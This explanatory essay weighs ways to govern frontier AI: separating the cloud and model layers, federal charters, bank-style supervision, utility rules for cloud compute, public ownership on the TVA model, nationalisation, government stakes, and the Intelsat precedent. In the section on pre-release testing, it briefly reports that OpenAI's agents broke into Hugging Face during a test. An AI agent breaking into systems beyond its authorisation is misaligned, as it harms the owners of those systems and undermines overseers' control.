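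Economists have a standard argument that separation can raise prices. Suppose that a cloud company can supply the computing behind one unit of an AI service for $20, that the developer has no other costs, and that customers buy 100 − P units at a price of P dollars. A monopolist that owns both layers maximizes its profit by charging $60 and selling 40 units. If it is split into two monopolists, the cloud company charges the developer $60, the developer adds its own margin and charges $80, and customers buy only 20 units. The companies also lose from the split, because their combined profits fall from $1,600 to $1,200.

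The damage depends on both layers being monopolies. If several developers compete, they push the final price down to the $60 they pay for computing, and separation costs customers nothing. The same holds if several clouds compete to serve a single developer. Both layers now have a handful of strong firms, so the actual loss is probably between zero and the textbook case, and closer to zero while developers keep undercutting one another.

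The engineering benefits of owning both chip design and model development are harder to assess. Google designs its chips and models together, which may save it a great deal of money. But Anthropic trains on chips that Google and Amazon designed, and it is not a subsidiary of either, so contracts can provide at least some of the benefits of common ownership. However, both suppliers own shares in Anthropic, and nobody knows how freely they would share their chip plans with a customer in which they had no stake.

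### Duties before and after release

Besides reserving three board seats, every company would have to appoint an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board, and recognise and bargain with its workers' union. Three directors on a board of nine or ten can see board papers and ask difficult questions, but they can't block a decision that the shareholders' directors want.

Executives would sign safety and compliance certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act has imposed a similar rule on the accounts of listed American companies since 2002, and a chief executive who wilfully certifies false accounts can go to prison. The threat gives executives a reason to demand evidence from their staff before they sign. But AI safety has nothing comparable to the detailed standards accountants use to judge whether a figure is true. A chief executive who certified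 a dangerous model as safe, sincerely believing it was, would not have committed perjury. The certifications would do more good if they covered checkable facts, such as whether the company ran a given test or reported every incident.

Companies would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before releasing them. Officials and certified non-profit organisations could continue testing the systems after release. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal adds a ban on deploying models with catastrophic risks, which include escaping human control, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, and facilitating crime. The crime criterion needs a threshold, because any model that can write a good business letter can also write a fraudulent one.

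Testing could also delay release. The Food and Drug Administration aims to complete an ordinary review of a new drug in ten months. The cost of reaching a given AI capability is estimated to halve every eight months, so if AI testing took as long as drug review, that cost would more than halve before a model reached customers. A release rule alone also would not cover models used inside a laboratory. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so approval before release would not have prevented the attack. The framework would address that risk through federal inspectors and a general legal duty on companies to identify and prevent systemic risks.

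Companies would also have to maintain an emergency shutdown system that federal inspectors could trigger by direct order. A developer that serves its model from data centres could comply, but one that publishes its weights could not, because it has no control over the copies other people have downloaded. Unless the final bill made an exception, this rule could end the open release of capable models by American companies and so remove one of the main limits on what the leading developers can charge.

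The final sanction is revocation of the charter, which Common Dreams compares to a corporate death penalty. Executives could also face criminal charges for reckless or repeated offences. Many of the terms that could lead to revocation have little to do with frontier compute. The framework would ban surveillance pricing, which uses personal data to charge each customer a different price. It would also restrict the use of copyrighted works, trade secrets and personal likenesses, and stop AI from denying people healthcare or housing. Jayapal thinks these harms come from the same business model and wants one law to cover them all. But a regulator that can close a company over any of a long list of breaches has great discretion over when to do so.

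### What bank supervisors can do that other regulators can't

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks, has closer contact with the firms it oversees than most regulators do, and much wider powers.

Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) inspect every national bank at least once a year, or every eighteen months if the bank is small and healthy, and work inside the largest banks year-round. They can read any record they ask for. If they find an "unsafe or unsound" practice, the agency can order the bank to stop it without showing that the bank broke a specific rule. It can also remove executives and bar them from the industry. Investors need a regulator's approval before they take control of a bank. In an emergency, the Comptroller can close a bank and hand it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) without asking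 a court first.

The power over unsafe practices may be the most useful of these for a technology that changes every few months, because regulators can't write rules against dangers that nobody has seen yet. Bank supervisors, however, can base their judgement partly on a bank's capital ratio. When capital falls below set levels, the law requires them to act, and at 2% of assets they normally have 90 days to appoint a receiver or conservator. AI has no equivalent measure, so an AI supervisor would have to rely more on opinion, which is easier for companies to contest and for politicians to influence.

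Wide powers don't guarantee prompt action either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its staff had seen many of the problems but had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix them.

Regulators are also reluctant to revoke a charter, their heaviest sanction. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and agreed to pay about $3 billion, but it kept its American charter. The Comptroller limited the growth of its assets instead. An AI regulator would probably treat a developer whose models ran inside thousands of other companies' products the same way, so it would need a milder penalty, such as a limit on how much compute the developer may use. It would also need a receiver to take over any company it closed.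 The FDIC can often move a failed bank's deposits to another bank over a weekend. An AI developer's receiver would have to keep the existing models running, guard the weights and find a buyer.

In return for all this, banks get federal insurance on their customers' deposits and can borrow from the Federal Reserve, and a national charter frees them from many state laws. Jayapal offers AI companies none of these benefits. Her charter would add to state and federal law without replacing it, so a company would gain only permission to continue operating.

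Senator Elizabeth Warren's 2018 Accountable Capitalism Act, which never reached a vote, would have required every American company with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to get a federal charter from a new office in the Department of Commerce. Directors would have had to consider workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders, and employees would have elected at least 40% of the board. State attorneys general could have asked the office to revoke a company's charter for repeated and serious lawbreaking. Revocation would have taken effect a year later, giving the company time to make its case to Congress.

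Warren's version would have been easier to administer. It covered companies based on revenue, which appears in their accounts, rather than valuation, which depends on what the last investor was willing to pay. An office would also have issued the charters without a vote in Congress. Her employee directors, at 40% of the board, would have had far more weight than a single union representative. But her bill didn't require safety testing or the separation of businesses, because she wanted to change whom companies serve, not to control a particular technology.

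### The public-utility route

Ganesh Sitaraman and Tejas Narechania, two law professors, start from the structure of the industry. In 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that he foresaw intelligence becoming "a utility like electricity or water". The phrase suggests a metered service that everyone buys. American law also imposes duties on utilities, and Sitaraman (2026) explains the origins of those duties in *AI as a Public Utility*.

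Lawmakers have treated a wide range of businesses as utilities, from railways, banks and telephone companies to grain elevators and blacksmiths. They had no strict test, but Sitaraman finds that these businesses tend to share certain features. Utilities tend to supply something that other businesses need. They usually sell services, which give the supplier power over customers because they can't be resold. They also face weaker competition because of factors such as natural monopoly, network effects, or the cost of switching suppliers.

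By this standard, cloud computing looks like the best candidate in the AI industry. Almost every developer needs it, nobody can stockpile it, and moving a large system from one cloud to another is slow and expensive. Cloud computing is a weak example of a natural monopoly, but the standard doesn't require one. Chips fit less well because they are goods, which a buyer can keep for years or resell. A model that customers use over the internet is a service, but an open-weight model is more like a good once someone has downloaded it.

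*Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023) warns that concentration in AI could threaten national security and resilience and hamper innovation. Utility law offers several tools against this concentration, and a legislature can apply different ones to different layers of the AI stack.

| Tool | What the law requires | What it is meant to prevent | Earlier example |
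|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | An operator must hold a permit and obey its conditions | Unfit or reckless operators | National banks |
| Structural separation | The owner of one layer may not own a business that depends on it | Favouring the owner's business over its rivals | A 1906 law that stopped railways from carrying coal from their own mines |
| Duty to serve | The supplier must accept every qualified customer on reasonable terms | Arbitrary refusals and cut-offs | Electricity and telephone companies |
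| Non-discrimination | Customers in the same position get the same price and quality | Secret discounts and favouritism | Railway rates after 1887 |

Jayapal's framework relies on licensing and separation. A March 2026 paper from Sitaraman's research centre, listed in Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, also supports separation. It recommends a "Glass-Steagall for AI" and utility-style regulation as reforms for Congress to consider if the boom in AI investment ends in a crash.

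### A cloud company that also sells a model

AWS rents computing power to AI developers. It also runs Bedrock, which gives customers access to many companies' models, and develops the Nova models, which compete with some of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an hour of one chip costs AWS $2 to provide and rents for $3. Renting that hour to a rival developer earns AWS $1 of profit. But if the rival uses it to improve or run a model that takes customers from Nova, and Nova loses $1.50 of profit as a result, AWS is 50 cents worse off overall. It will therefore refuse to rent the chip or ask for at least $3.50.

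In general, an integrated company gains from renting to a rival only if m > l, where m is its rental margin on an hour of compute and l is the profit it loses on its own model because the rival has that hour. Separating the cloud business from the model business makes l zero, so a cloud company with no model of its own would rent to anyone who paid $3.

Amazon rents a great deal of compute to Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models through Bedrock, so m probably exceeds l in that case. Amazon also owns shares in Anthropic. If it owns a fraction s of a rival that earns r from the hour, the condition becomes m + sr > l. The shareholding therefore makes Amazon a better supplier to Anthropic, but it also gives Amazon another reason to disfavour everyone else. Jayapal's rules would remove both Amazon's own model and its shares in Anthropic.

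A duty to serve without separation would leave Nova inside Amazon but require AWS to rent to every qualified customer on published terms. AWS could charge the Nova team the same $3 as everyone else and still favour it, because the payment would stay within Amazon. Nova's computing would really cost the group $2, while a rival would pay the full $3. AWS could also give Nova the newest chips first, list it first in Bedrock, or study how customers use competing models. Regulators would have to check for all of this every year. Separation is more drastic but would leave them much less to monitor.

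Even a separated cloud company could favour some customers over others. *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) objects to the large discounts and free credits that cloud companies give AI developers under agreements whose details are mostly secret. It compares these deals with the rebates of up to 50% that railways secretly paid to Standard Oil while farmers paid the full rate. Under a non-discrimination rule, AWS would have to publish its prices and offer the same discount to anyone who committed to buying the same amount. The rule could hurt start-ups, which it is supposed to protect, because they receive many of the free credits. A regulator could allow credits that were open to every start-up on equal terms, though a cloud company might then offer fewer of them.

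Shortages are the hardest part of a duty to serve. If customers want more chips than a cloud company has, somebody must decide who waits. American oil pipelines, which have a duty to carry everyone's oil, commonly cut every shipper's volume by the same percentage during a shortage. Under the same rule, a developer that had asked for 100,000 chips might receive 60,000, and a training run that would have taken about seventeen days would take about twenty-nine. Most developers could tolerate that delay. But laboratories often commit to years of payments to get a cloud company to build them a cluster, and they would be less willing to do so if latecomers could claim a share of it. Exempting those clusters would protect that investment but leave much of the world's frontier compute outside the rule. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a reasonable price.

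Safety can conflict with open access. Nie and colleagues criticize Amazon for cutting off Parler, a social network popular with Donald Trump's supporters, after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and they don't think private companies should make such decisions alone. A government worried about dangerous AI, however, may want a cloud company to cut off a suspicious customer within minutes. The two aims are compatible if the law lists the grounds for refusal and gives the customer a quick appeal, but the list would need frequent revision as the dangers changed.

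Nie and colleagues suggest that the states could begin by giving their public utility commissions power over cloud prices, access and compatibility between providers. Judging by the history of railway regulation, this would probably not work for long, because most cloud computing crosses state lines. Several states regulated railway rates in the 1870s and 1880s, until the Supreme Court ruled in 1886 that they had no power over interstate journeys. Congress created the first federal railway commission the following year.

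## What would a publicly owned AI corporation look like?

A government that doubts it can regulate private owners of compute could own the machines itself, or the companies that build the models. Americans who favour this usually point to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* compares today's technology executives with Henry Ford, who tried to buy the site where the TVA began.

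### Muscle Shoals and the 1933 Act

During the First World War, the federal government began building a hydroelectric dam and two nitrate plants at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, to make explosives without Chilean saltpetre. The war ended before the dam was ready. In 1921 Henry Ford bid for the plants and a lease on the dam, promising cheap fertiliser and an industrial city with a million jobs. The House of Representatives voted to accept his offer in 1924, but the Senate never did. Senator George Norris of Nebraska, who led the opposition, objected that Ford would pay $5 million for plants that had cost more than $80 million. Ford also wanted the dam for a hundred years, while federal law gave other power companies fifty at most. Ford withdrew his bid in October 1924. Norris spent years trying to put the site under public operation, and two presidents blocked his bills before Franklin Roosevelt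 signed the Tennessee Valley Authority Act in 1933.

The Act created the TVA as a corporation with three directors, whom the president chose with the Senate's consent. The TVA could build dams, power stations and transmission lines, take land by compulsory purchase, and make fertiliser. It could sell electricity under contracts of up to twenty years, but had to give towns and cooperatives priority. It could set the prices at which they resold the electricity, and it could hire staff outside the civil-service rules.

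Congress paid for the Tennessee Valley Authority's early dams, but since 1959 the TVA's power business has had to support itself. The TVA sells bonds, which the federal government doesn't guarantee, and the law caps the amount outstanding at $30 billion. It has no private shareholders to pay, and it must set its rates high enough to cover its running costs and debts but otherwise as low as feasible.

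### Public prices as a yardstick

Roosevelt wanted public power to provide a check on private electricity prices as well as cheap power for one valley. State commissions that regulated private power companies had to rely largely on the companies' own figures for what electricity cost. In his 1932 campaign, he argued that a few public power projects could serve as a "yardstick". If a public producer charged less than its private neighbours and still covered its costs, the neighbours would have to explain why they couldn't.

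The TVA's first household rates were 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for the first 50 each month and 2 cents for the next 150, when the average American household paid about 5.5 cents. Nearby private companies cut their prices too. They also complained, with some justification, that the comparison was unfair because the TVA borrowed cheaply, paid no federal income tax and charged part of the cost of its dams to flood control and navigation. In 1939 the main private power company in Tennessee sold its electric system to the TVA and local governments for about $78 million, so much of the valley no longer had a private price to compare with the TVA's.

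The economist Andrei Shleifer gave yardstick competition a formal version in 1985. A regulator lets each firm charge the average cost of the other firms in the comparison:

p_i = (sum of c_j over all firms j other than i) / (n − 1)

Here p_i is the price firm i may charge, c_j is firm j's cost per unit, and n is the number of firms. A firm's own costs do not affect its price, so it keeps whatever it saves. Suppose providing one chip for an hour costs a private cloud company $2.00, a second private company $2.20, and a public corporation $1.80. The first company may charge $2.00 and breaks even. The second may charge only $1.90 and loses 30 cents an hour until it cuts its costs. This loss is a useful incentive if the public corporation's costs are lower because it runs its data centres better, but an unfair penalty if they are lower only because it borrows more cheaply. The regulator therefore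 has to adjust for interest, taxes and the age of the chips before it compares the firms' costs.

A public buyer can also reveal suppliers' prices. In 1959 the TVA disclosed that several manufacturers had sent it identical sealed bids, and the federal investigation that followed uncovered a price-fixing ring among electrical equipment makers. A public compute corporation that published what it paid for chips and rented capacity would give regulators similar evidence about an industry whose biggest discounts are mostly secret.

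### Dams last for decades, chips for about five years

Wilson Dam at Muscle Shoals has generated power for about a century. Cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years. The difference matters because cheap borrowing is one of the main advantages of public ownership. A loan of K dollars at interest rate r, repaid in equal instalments over n years, costs

K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

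each year. Suppose that a public corporation can borrow at 4% and a private owner needs a return of 10%.

| Asset costing $1 billion | Yearly cost at 4% | Yearly cost at 10% | Saving from public borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam lasting 50 years | $46.6 million | $100.9 million | 54% |
| Chips lasting 5 years | $224.6 million | $263.8 million | 15% |

Low-cost public financing cuts the yearly cost of the dam by more than half, but the cost of the chips by only 15%. A public data centre that left 15% more of its chips idle than a private one would lose its entire cost advantage on them.

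A compute corporation would also have to keep building indefinitely to maintain its share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that this total is doubling every seven months, a rate that would increase it about 380-fold in five years. A public cluster that started with 1% of the total and never expanded would have less than 0.003% when its chips wore out five years later. The TVA's borrowing limit would cover about two weeks of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend in 2026.

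The TVA's dams also ran on free water, while a compute corporation would pay for its electricity and for chips priced to include Nvidia's profit margin. A household in Tennessee could usually buy power from only one company, so a cheaper public supplier nearby put pressure on a monopolist, but AI developers can already choose among several cloud providers.

The legal form carries over much better than the economics. Congress could give a compute corporation its own board, revenue and hiring rules, and require it to serve public customers first. Those customers would be universities, hospitals and government agencies instead of the towns and cooperatives.

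### Four ways for a government to provide AI

In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (September 2024), Sitaraman and Pascal use "public AI" to mean government ownership and operation of some layers of the AI industry, combined with utility-style rules for the industry's private firms. They want public data centres, public models and many more AI experts employed by the federal government. They consider the existing American programmes too small and too dependent on private companies. For example, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot that gives researchers access to compute and data, relies on contributions from the dominant AI firms.

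Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, sort the programmes of nine governments into four approaches. Many countries mix them.

| Approach | How it works | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced provision | The government obtains AI services from private firms | NAIRR pilot, IndiaAI | Can entrench the dominant firms and leaves officials with little expertise |
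| Networked collaboration | The government funds universities and research institutes | New York's Empire AI, Canada's AI institutes | Needs long-term funding and has a limited scope |
| State-corporate fusion | The state invests in companies and steers them | China, United Arab Emirates | Makes it hard to tell public benefit from private gain |
| Public options | The government builds and runs its own AI resources | Japan's ABCI computing system | Needs sustained spending and skilled public staff |

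Outsourcing is quick. IndiaAI secured access to more than 18,000 chips from ten companies, which keep the hardware and offer discounted rates for an initial 36 months. But the programme gives work to the lowest bidders first, and critics say this favours old chips. State-corporate fusion gives a government the most influence over private developers, though Sitaraman and Parek doubt it would work in a country whose government doesn't already have power over its large companies.

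Of the possible designs, a public option most resembles the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI), for example, serves commercial users as well as public researchers, so companies dissatisfied with private clouds have an alternative. But a public option can put pressure on private providers' prices only if it has enough chips to take a noticeable share of their customers.

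### How much compute governments have

In 2025 the largest known AI supercomputer was the first Colossus cluster, built in Memphis by Elon Musk's xAI, which had about 200,000 AI chips and drew around 300 megawatts. Companies have since built bigger ones, so the percentages below overstate the size of the public programmes relative to today's largest clusters. The comparison is also rough because the chips differ in speed.

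| Programme | Who owns the machines | Chips | Share of Colossus in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's Jupiter | Public bodies | 24,000 | 12% |
| IndiaAI | Ten private companies | Over 18,000 | 9% |
| UK's Isambard-AI and Dawn | Public research bodies | About 6,500 | 3% |
| Japan's ABCI | A public research institute | About 6,100 | 3% |
| New York's Empire AI | A consortium of universities | A few hundred in its first machines | Under 1% |
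| US NAIRR pilot | Private donors and existing research centres | No large cluster of its own | – |
| California's CalCompute | Nobody yet | None; a 2025 law ordered a plan | – |
| Each planned EU gigafactory | Public–private partnerships | About 100,000 | 50% |

The largest private cluster of 2025, xAI's Colossus, had about eight times as many chips as Jupiter and thirty times as many as Britain's two machines combined. All the public programmes already operating had about 55,000 chips between them, little more than a quarter of Colossus's total. The European Commission's plan for up to five gigafactories is the only one in the table that approaches the scale of a frontier company, and each gigafactory would still be half the size of Colossus in 2025.

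Budgets show a similar gap. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that a full NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over six years, and the first stage of the British programme cost £500 million. Abecassis and colleagues estimate the cost of the cluster for the leading training run of 2026 at $5.7 billion.

Public buyers have also struggled to avoid Nvidia, the dominant supplier. According to Sitaraman and Parek, the designers of Britain's programme chose Intel chips because Nvidia's CUDA software would have tied them to Nvidia hardware. Their account fits Dawn, at Cambridge, but the much larger Isambard-AI, at Bristol, runs on Nvidia chips.

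### Staying behind the frontier on purpose

A public body doesn't have to match the largest companies to be useful. In *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*, written with the data scientist Nathan Sanders, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that Canada should build a public model with the C$2 billion it has set aside for compute over five years. He wants Canada to follow the example of Switzerland's Apertus, a model with 70 billion weights that two universities and the national supercomputing centre released for free in September 2025. Schneier puts Apertus a year or two behind the best commercial models, but thinks that is good enough for most uses.

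The arithmetic supports him on cost. If training costs keep falling and the largest runs keep growing at the rates Epoch AI estimates, a developer one year behind the leader pays about an eighth of the leader's current training bill, and a developer two years behind pays a sixty-fourth. If the leading run of 2026 costs $1.1 billion, they would pay about $140 million and $17 million. Canada could afford either, even with the added cost of staff and failed experiments.

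It is less clear why Canadians would use a public model. Companies already give models away, and in 2024 these were about six months behind the frontier. A public model a year or two behind would have to compete with them. The better argument for a public model is that public institutions would set its rules. Schneier wants them to decide how a model uses copyrighted work, who gets access when capacity runs short, and when an operator should tell the police about a user's violent messages. He also worries that American AI companies answer to American law and increasingly to President Trump. A Canadian model would reduce Canada's dependence on those companies, but it would give Ottawa no control over frontier models developed elsewhere.

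Alberta has considered a much narrower role. A leaked cabinet document proposed Crown corporations (state-owned companies) to build and operate pipelines carrying natural gas to data centres across the province. According to *Despite UCP scheme to fuel AI data centres* (Climenhaga, 2026), an opinion column that draws on reporting by The Narwhal, the plan would also force private companies to invest. Climenhaga supports Crown corporations in general but thinks this plan aims to raise gas prices to benefit producers and the provincial treasury. As of September 2026, the plan was still a proposal. The corporations would own pipelines but no compute, so they would have little control over what the data centres did unless the province attached conditions to the gas.

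### Nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic

Buying an existing frontier developer would be quicker than building one. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose that the federal government take over the two companies if investors give up on them, and divide each in two. They think the companies may never make a lasting profit, because a frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, rival models perform similarly, and competitors only a few months behind give theirs away. The product side of each company would become something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight. The computing side would operate like a public water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and strictly regulated prices.

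Investors are still funding AI companies, though more cautiously. In November 2026 OpenAI raised $11 billion at a valuation of about $1.25 trillion, according to Arab 48's *تمويل جديد لـ"أوبن إيه آي" بقيمة 11 مليار دولار* (2026). It had hoped to raise $30 billion at $1.5 trillion, and some investors had cut their estimate of Anthropic's value at its planned stock-market debut from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. This is far from the collapse that would trigger the plan, which no American government has adopted.

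Taking over OpenAI and Anthropic would give a government little of the computing hardware the proposal requires, because the companies own very little. The government would mostly acquire rental contracts and the bills for them. To get the machines, it would also have to buy out Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon or Google, or wait for a crash to leave their data centres half empty and cheap. Regional ownership suits serving a finished model to users, which many separate data centres can do. It suits frontier training less well, because developers usually want one very large cluster, or a few closely linked ones.

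One argument for a takeover is that rivals give away equivalent models a few months later, but if they do, the public could use those models and let the companies fail. Schneier and Sanders answer that the companies' scientists are valuable even if the shares are not. But keeping those scientists would be difficult because the plan would align their pay with the civil service, whose ordinary scale stops just below $200,000 a year. Schneier and Sanders accept that some would leave. Google, which funds much of its AI research from advertising, could hire them.

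### A practitioner's objections

Glenn Lockwood, who has worked on supercomputers for government laboratories and industry, responded to Sitaraman and Pascal with an irritated line-by-line commentary, *A critique of the call for public AI*. He calls hiring the biggest obstacle. He ridicules their hope for an affordable, mission-driven staff because people who can build frontier systems can earn far more elsewhere. In his experience, slow decisions and tolerance of poor performance also drive good engineers out of government.

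His point about pay is a strong objection to a government department but a weaker one to a corporation. The TVA sets salaries by comparison with private utilities and paid its chief executive about $10 million in 2023. The Energy Department's laboratories avoid civil-service pay by having contractors run them, as UT-Battelle does at Oak Ridge. Lockwood admires that arrangement, but it fits badly with Schneier and Sanders's plan to copy the national laboratories and impose civil-service salaries. Even a corporation would struggle to hire the most sought-after researchers, since Meta reportedly offered a few of them more than $100 million each in 2025.

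Lockwood also asks what happens to a public data centre when Congress fails to pass a budget. If 100,000 chips could each earn $3 an hour, leaving them idle would cost $7.2 million a day, or about $310 million over a 43-day shutdown like the one in autumn 2025. The TVA avoids this problem because its customers fund it. A compute corporation could do the same, but it would then need enough paying customers to support any free access for universities.

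Lockwood considers it "not tractable, full stop" for the government to train its own frontier models for safety research, as Sitaraman and Pascal want. He overstates the financial obstacle. Schneier and Sanders put the research and development portfolio that Congress oversees at $200 billion. The $5.7 billion cluster of 2026 would take about 3% of one year's total, and the $20.6 billion cluster that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028 would take about 10%, so Congress could afford either. The government would still need to find the staff and make decisions fast enough, and Lockwood's experience carries more weight on those points.

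Sitaraman and Pascal also make a yardstick argument, that private contractors would have to offer the government better prices and deliver on time if it could develop AI in-house. Lockwood replies that a company short of chips and engineers can ignore a demanding customer because it has others who pay more. Both may be right at different times. While compute is scarce, threatening to build in-house has little effect because the supplier loses nothing by walking away. In a slump, suppliers would have reason to compete for the government's business, but the threat would be credible only from a public body that had kept its staff and machines when they were expensive.

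### Owning shares without running the company

Some plans would give shares in AI companies to the public and leave the companies intact. The control these shares provide depends on their voting rights and on who exercises them.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the public to have both ownership and control of AI companies. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) reports that he expects the fund to be worth nearly $7 trillion. The president would nominate and the Senate would confirm seven commissioners, who would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt the public. An early description in PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI* also included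 equal government representation on each company's board. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), which covers the published text, mentions a board for the fund but no government seats on company boards.

With half the votes, the fund could normally block any decision that needs a majority of shareholders, and could often win the vote. If holders of 80% of the other shares voted, the fund would cast 50 of every 90 votes, or about 56%. But shareholders vote on directors and mergers, and rarely on whether to train or release a particular model. Without board seats, the commissioners would have to influence such decisions indirectly, by replacing directors who ignored them. The fund's voting power would also depend on the type of shares it held. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes with less than 15% of the stock, because his shares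 carry ten votes each.

The financial promises are harder to believe. The bill would allow Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year. For a $7 trillion fund, that is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per American. The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Private shareholders would receive the same dividends on their half, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total, more than the roughly $630 billion that all the companies in the S&P 500 paid in 2024. Roll Call notes that Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit.

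In June 2026, Roll Call described the bill as unnumbered and unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Sanders could reintroduce it in the next Congress, but the new Democratic majorities are too small to override a veto.

OpenAI's reported offer of a 5% stake to the government is far more modest. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Sam Altman suggested the government hold equal stakes in all the leading American developers through a single vehicle. The OpenAI stake was worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation and would be worth about $62.5 billion at the November one. Even with full voting rights, a 5% shareholder could block almost nothing alone. In late November, Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* described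 the stake only as something Altman had discussed in July, and reported no deal.

The Trump administration has become a shareholder in many other companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. Cato analyst Tad DeHaven says the government acted without approval from Congress and objects that it now has a financial stake in companies it regulates. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals, including some that only give a right to shares later, and puts the total at about $30 billion. The largest is the 9.9% stake in Intel, which cost $8.9 billion in August 2025 and was recently worth about $41 billion. It gives the government very little control, because the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors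 on most matters.

A government can also control a company while owning almost none of it. The U.S. government's 2025 "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or closing plants early. Kim reports that some advocates want similar shares in AI companies, with a veto when public safety is at risk. A golden share could in principle let the government block the release of a model or the sale of a cluster, which an ordinary 5% holding could not do. It would cost the company's investors much less than Sanders's tax, but it would pay the public nothing.

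Informal government pressure on a company can work even when the government owns no shares. In November 2026, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him, and CBS News describes the White House as instrumental in his return. The government owned no stake in Nvidia, although Trump said afterwards that it was "probably not too late" to take one.

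## Should one authorised project build frontier AI?

Public ownership would not by itself stop AI developers from racing one another. Some writers would therefore give one project the sole right to build the most capable models and have several governments share control of it. Their main precedent is Intelsat, an international satellite network that Comsat, an American chartered corporation, managed for the network's first fifteen years.

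### A chartered corporation for satellites

In the summer of 1960, AT&T, which carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States, told the federal communications regulator that it planned a global satellite network. It was working on medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky, so a network needs many of them and expensive ground stations to track them. A geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres up, stays above the same spot on Earth, so a much simpler ground station can use it. AT&T's system would probably have been the quickest way to link America and Europe, but it would have done little for poor countries. The American government wanted to reach those countries because it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence there, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose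 Hadshar.

Officials disagreed about who should own the network. The Defense Department preferred a private company because it feared that legislation would take too long. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with foreign governments, and the Justice Department wanted public ownership to prevent a monopoly. The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 was a compromise that created Comsat, a private corporation with a mandate to build a global system with other countries.

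Communications companies held half of Comsat's shares and the public held the other half. Each group elected six of the fifteen directors, and the president appointed the remaining three. Comsat raised $200 million by selling its shares in June 1964. AT&T bought about 29% of them, but the Act stopped any communications company from voting for more than three directors. The president's three directors, like the three in Jayapal's framework, could not outvote the rest.

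In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat. Intelsat owned the satellites, a committee of its members governed it, and Comsat ran it from day to day. Comsat was also Intelsat's largest owner and cast the American votes on the committee.

### Votes and money inside Intelsat

Negotiators based each member's votes on its expected use of the system, which they estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. The United States began with 61%, the European members together had 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5%. New members could receive at most 17% of the votes, which the founders gave up in proportion to their shares, so the American share could not fall below 61% × 0.83 = 50.6%. MacAskill and Hadshar put the starting American share at 60.1%, which would have let it fall to 49.9%,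 although they also say that the United States always kept a majority.

The United States could block any decision, but it needed other members' votes to pass the important ones. Fourteen kinds of decision required 12.5% of the votes beyond the American share, so at least one European member had to agree. If the committee was still deadlocked after sixty days over a budget, a contract or a launch, the requirement fell to 8.5%, which Canada, Japan and Australia could supply without Europe. In practice, the committee made most decisions unanimously.

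Intelsat's members paid for its satellites and for using them, and received a return on their investment. Suppose, with invented figures, that Intelsat collected $50 million a year in charges and had $40 million left after running costs. A member with 10% of the investment and 10% of the traffic would pay $5 million and get $4 million back. If Intelsat doubled its prices and traffic stayed the same, the member would pay $10 million and get $9 million back, so its net cost would still be $1 million. A member whose share of the investment matched its share of the traffic therefore had little to gain or lose from high prices, but this protection disappears when the owners and customers are different.

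Comsat bought the technology from outside manufacturers through competitive contracts. A member's companies received work in proportion to its investment, but only if they matched their competitors on price and quality. Members also had free access to all of Intelsat's inventions and technical data, and could own ground stations.

### How the monopoly ended

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, helped greatly by American control of rockets. A 1965 presidential directive banned launches of rival communications satellites from the United States, and Western Europe had no rocket capable of launching them. When France and Germany built a satellite, Symphonie, they had to launch it on an American rocket in 1974, and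 the United States insisted that they not use it commercially.

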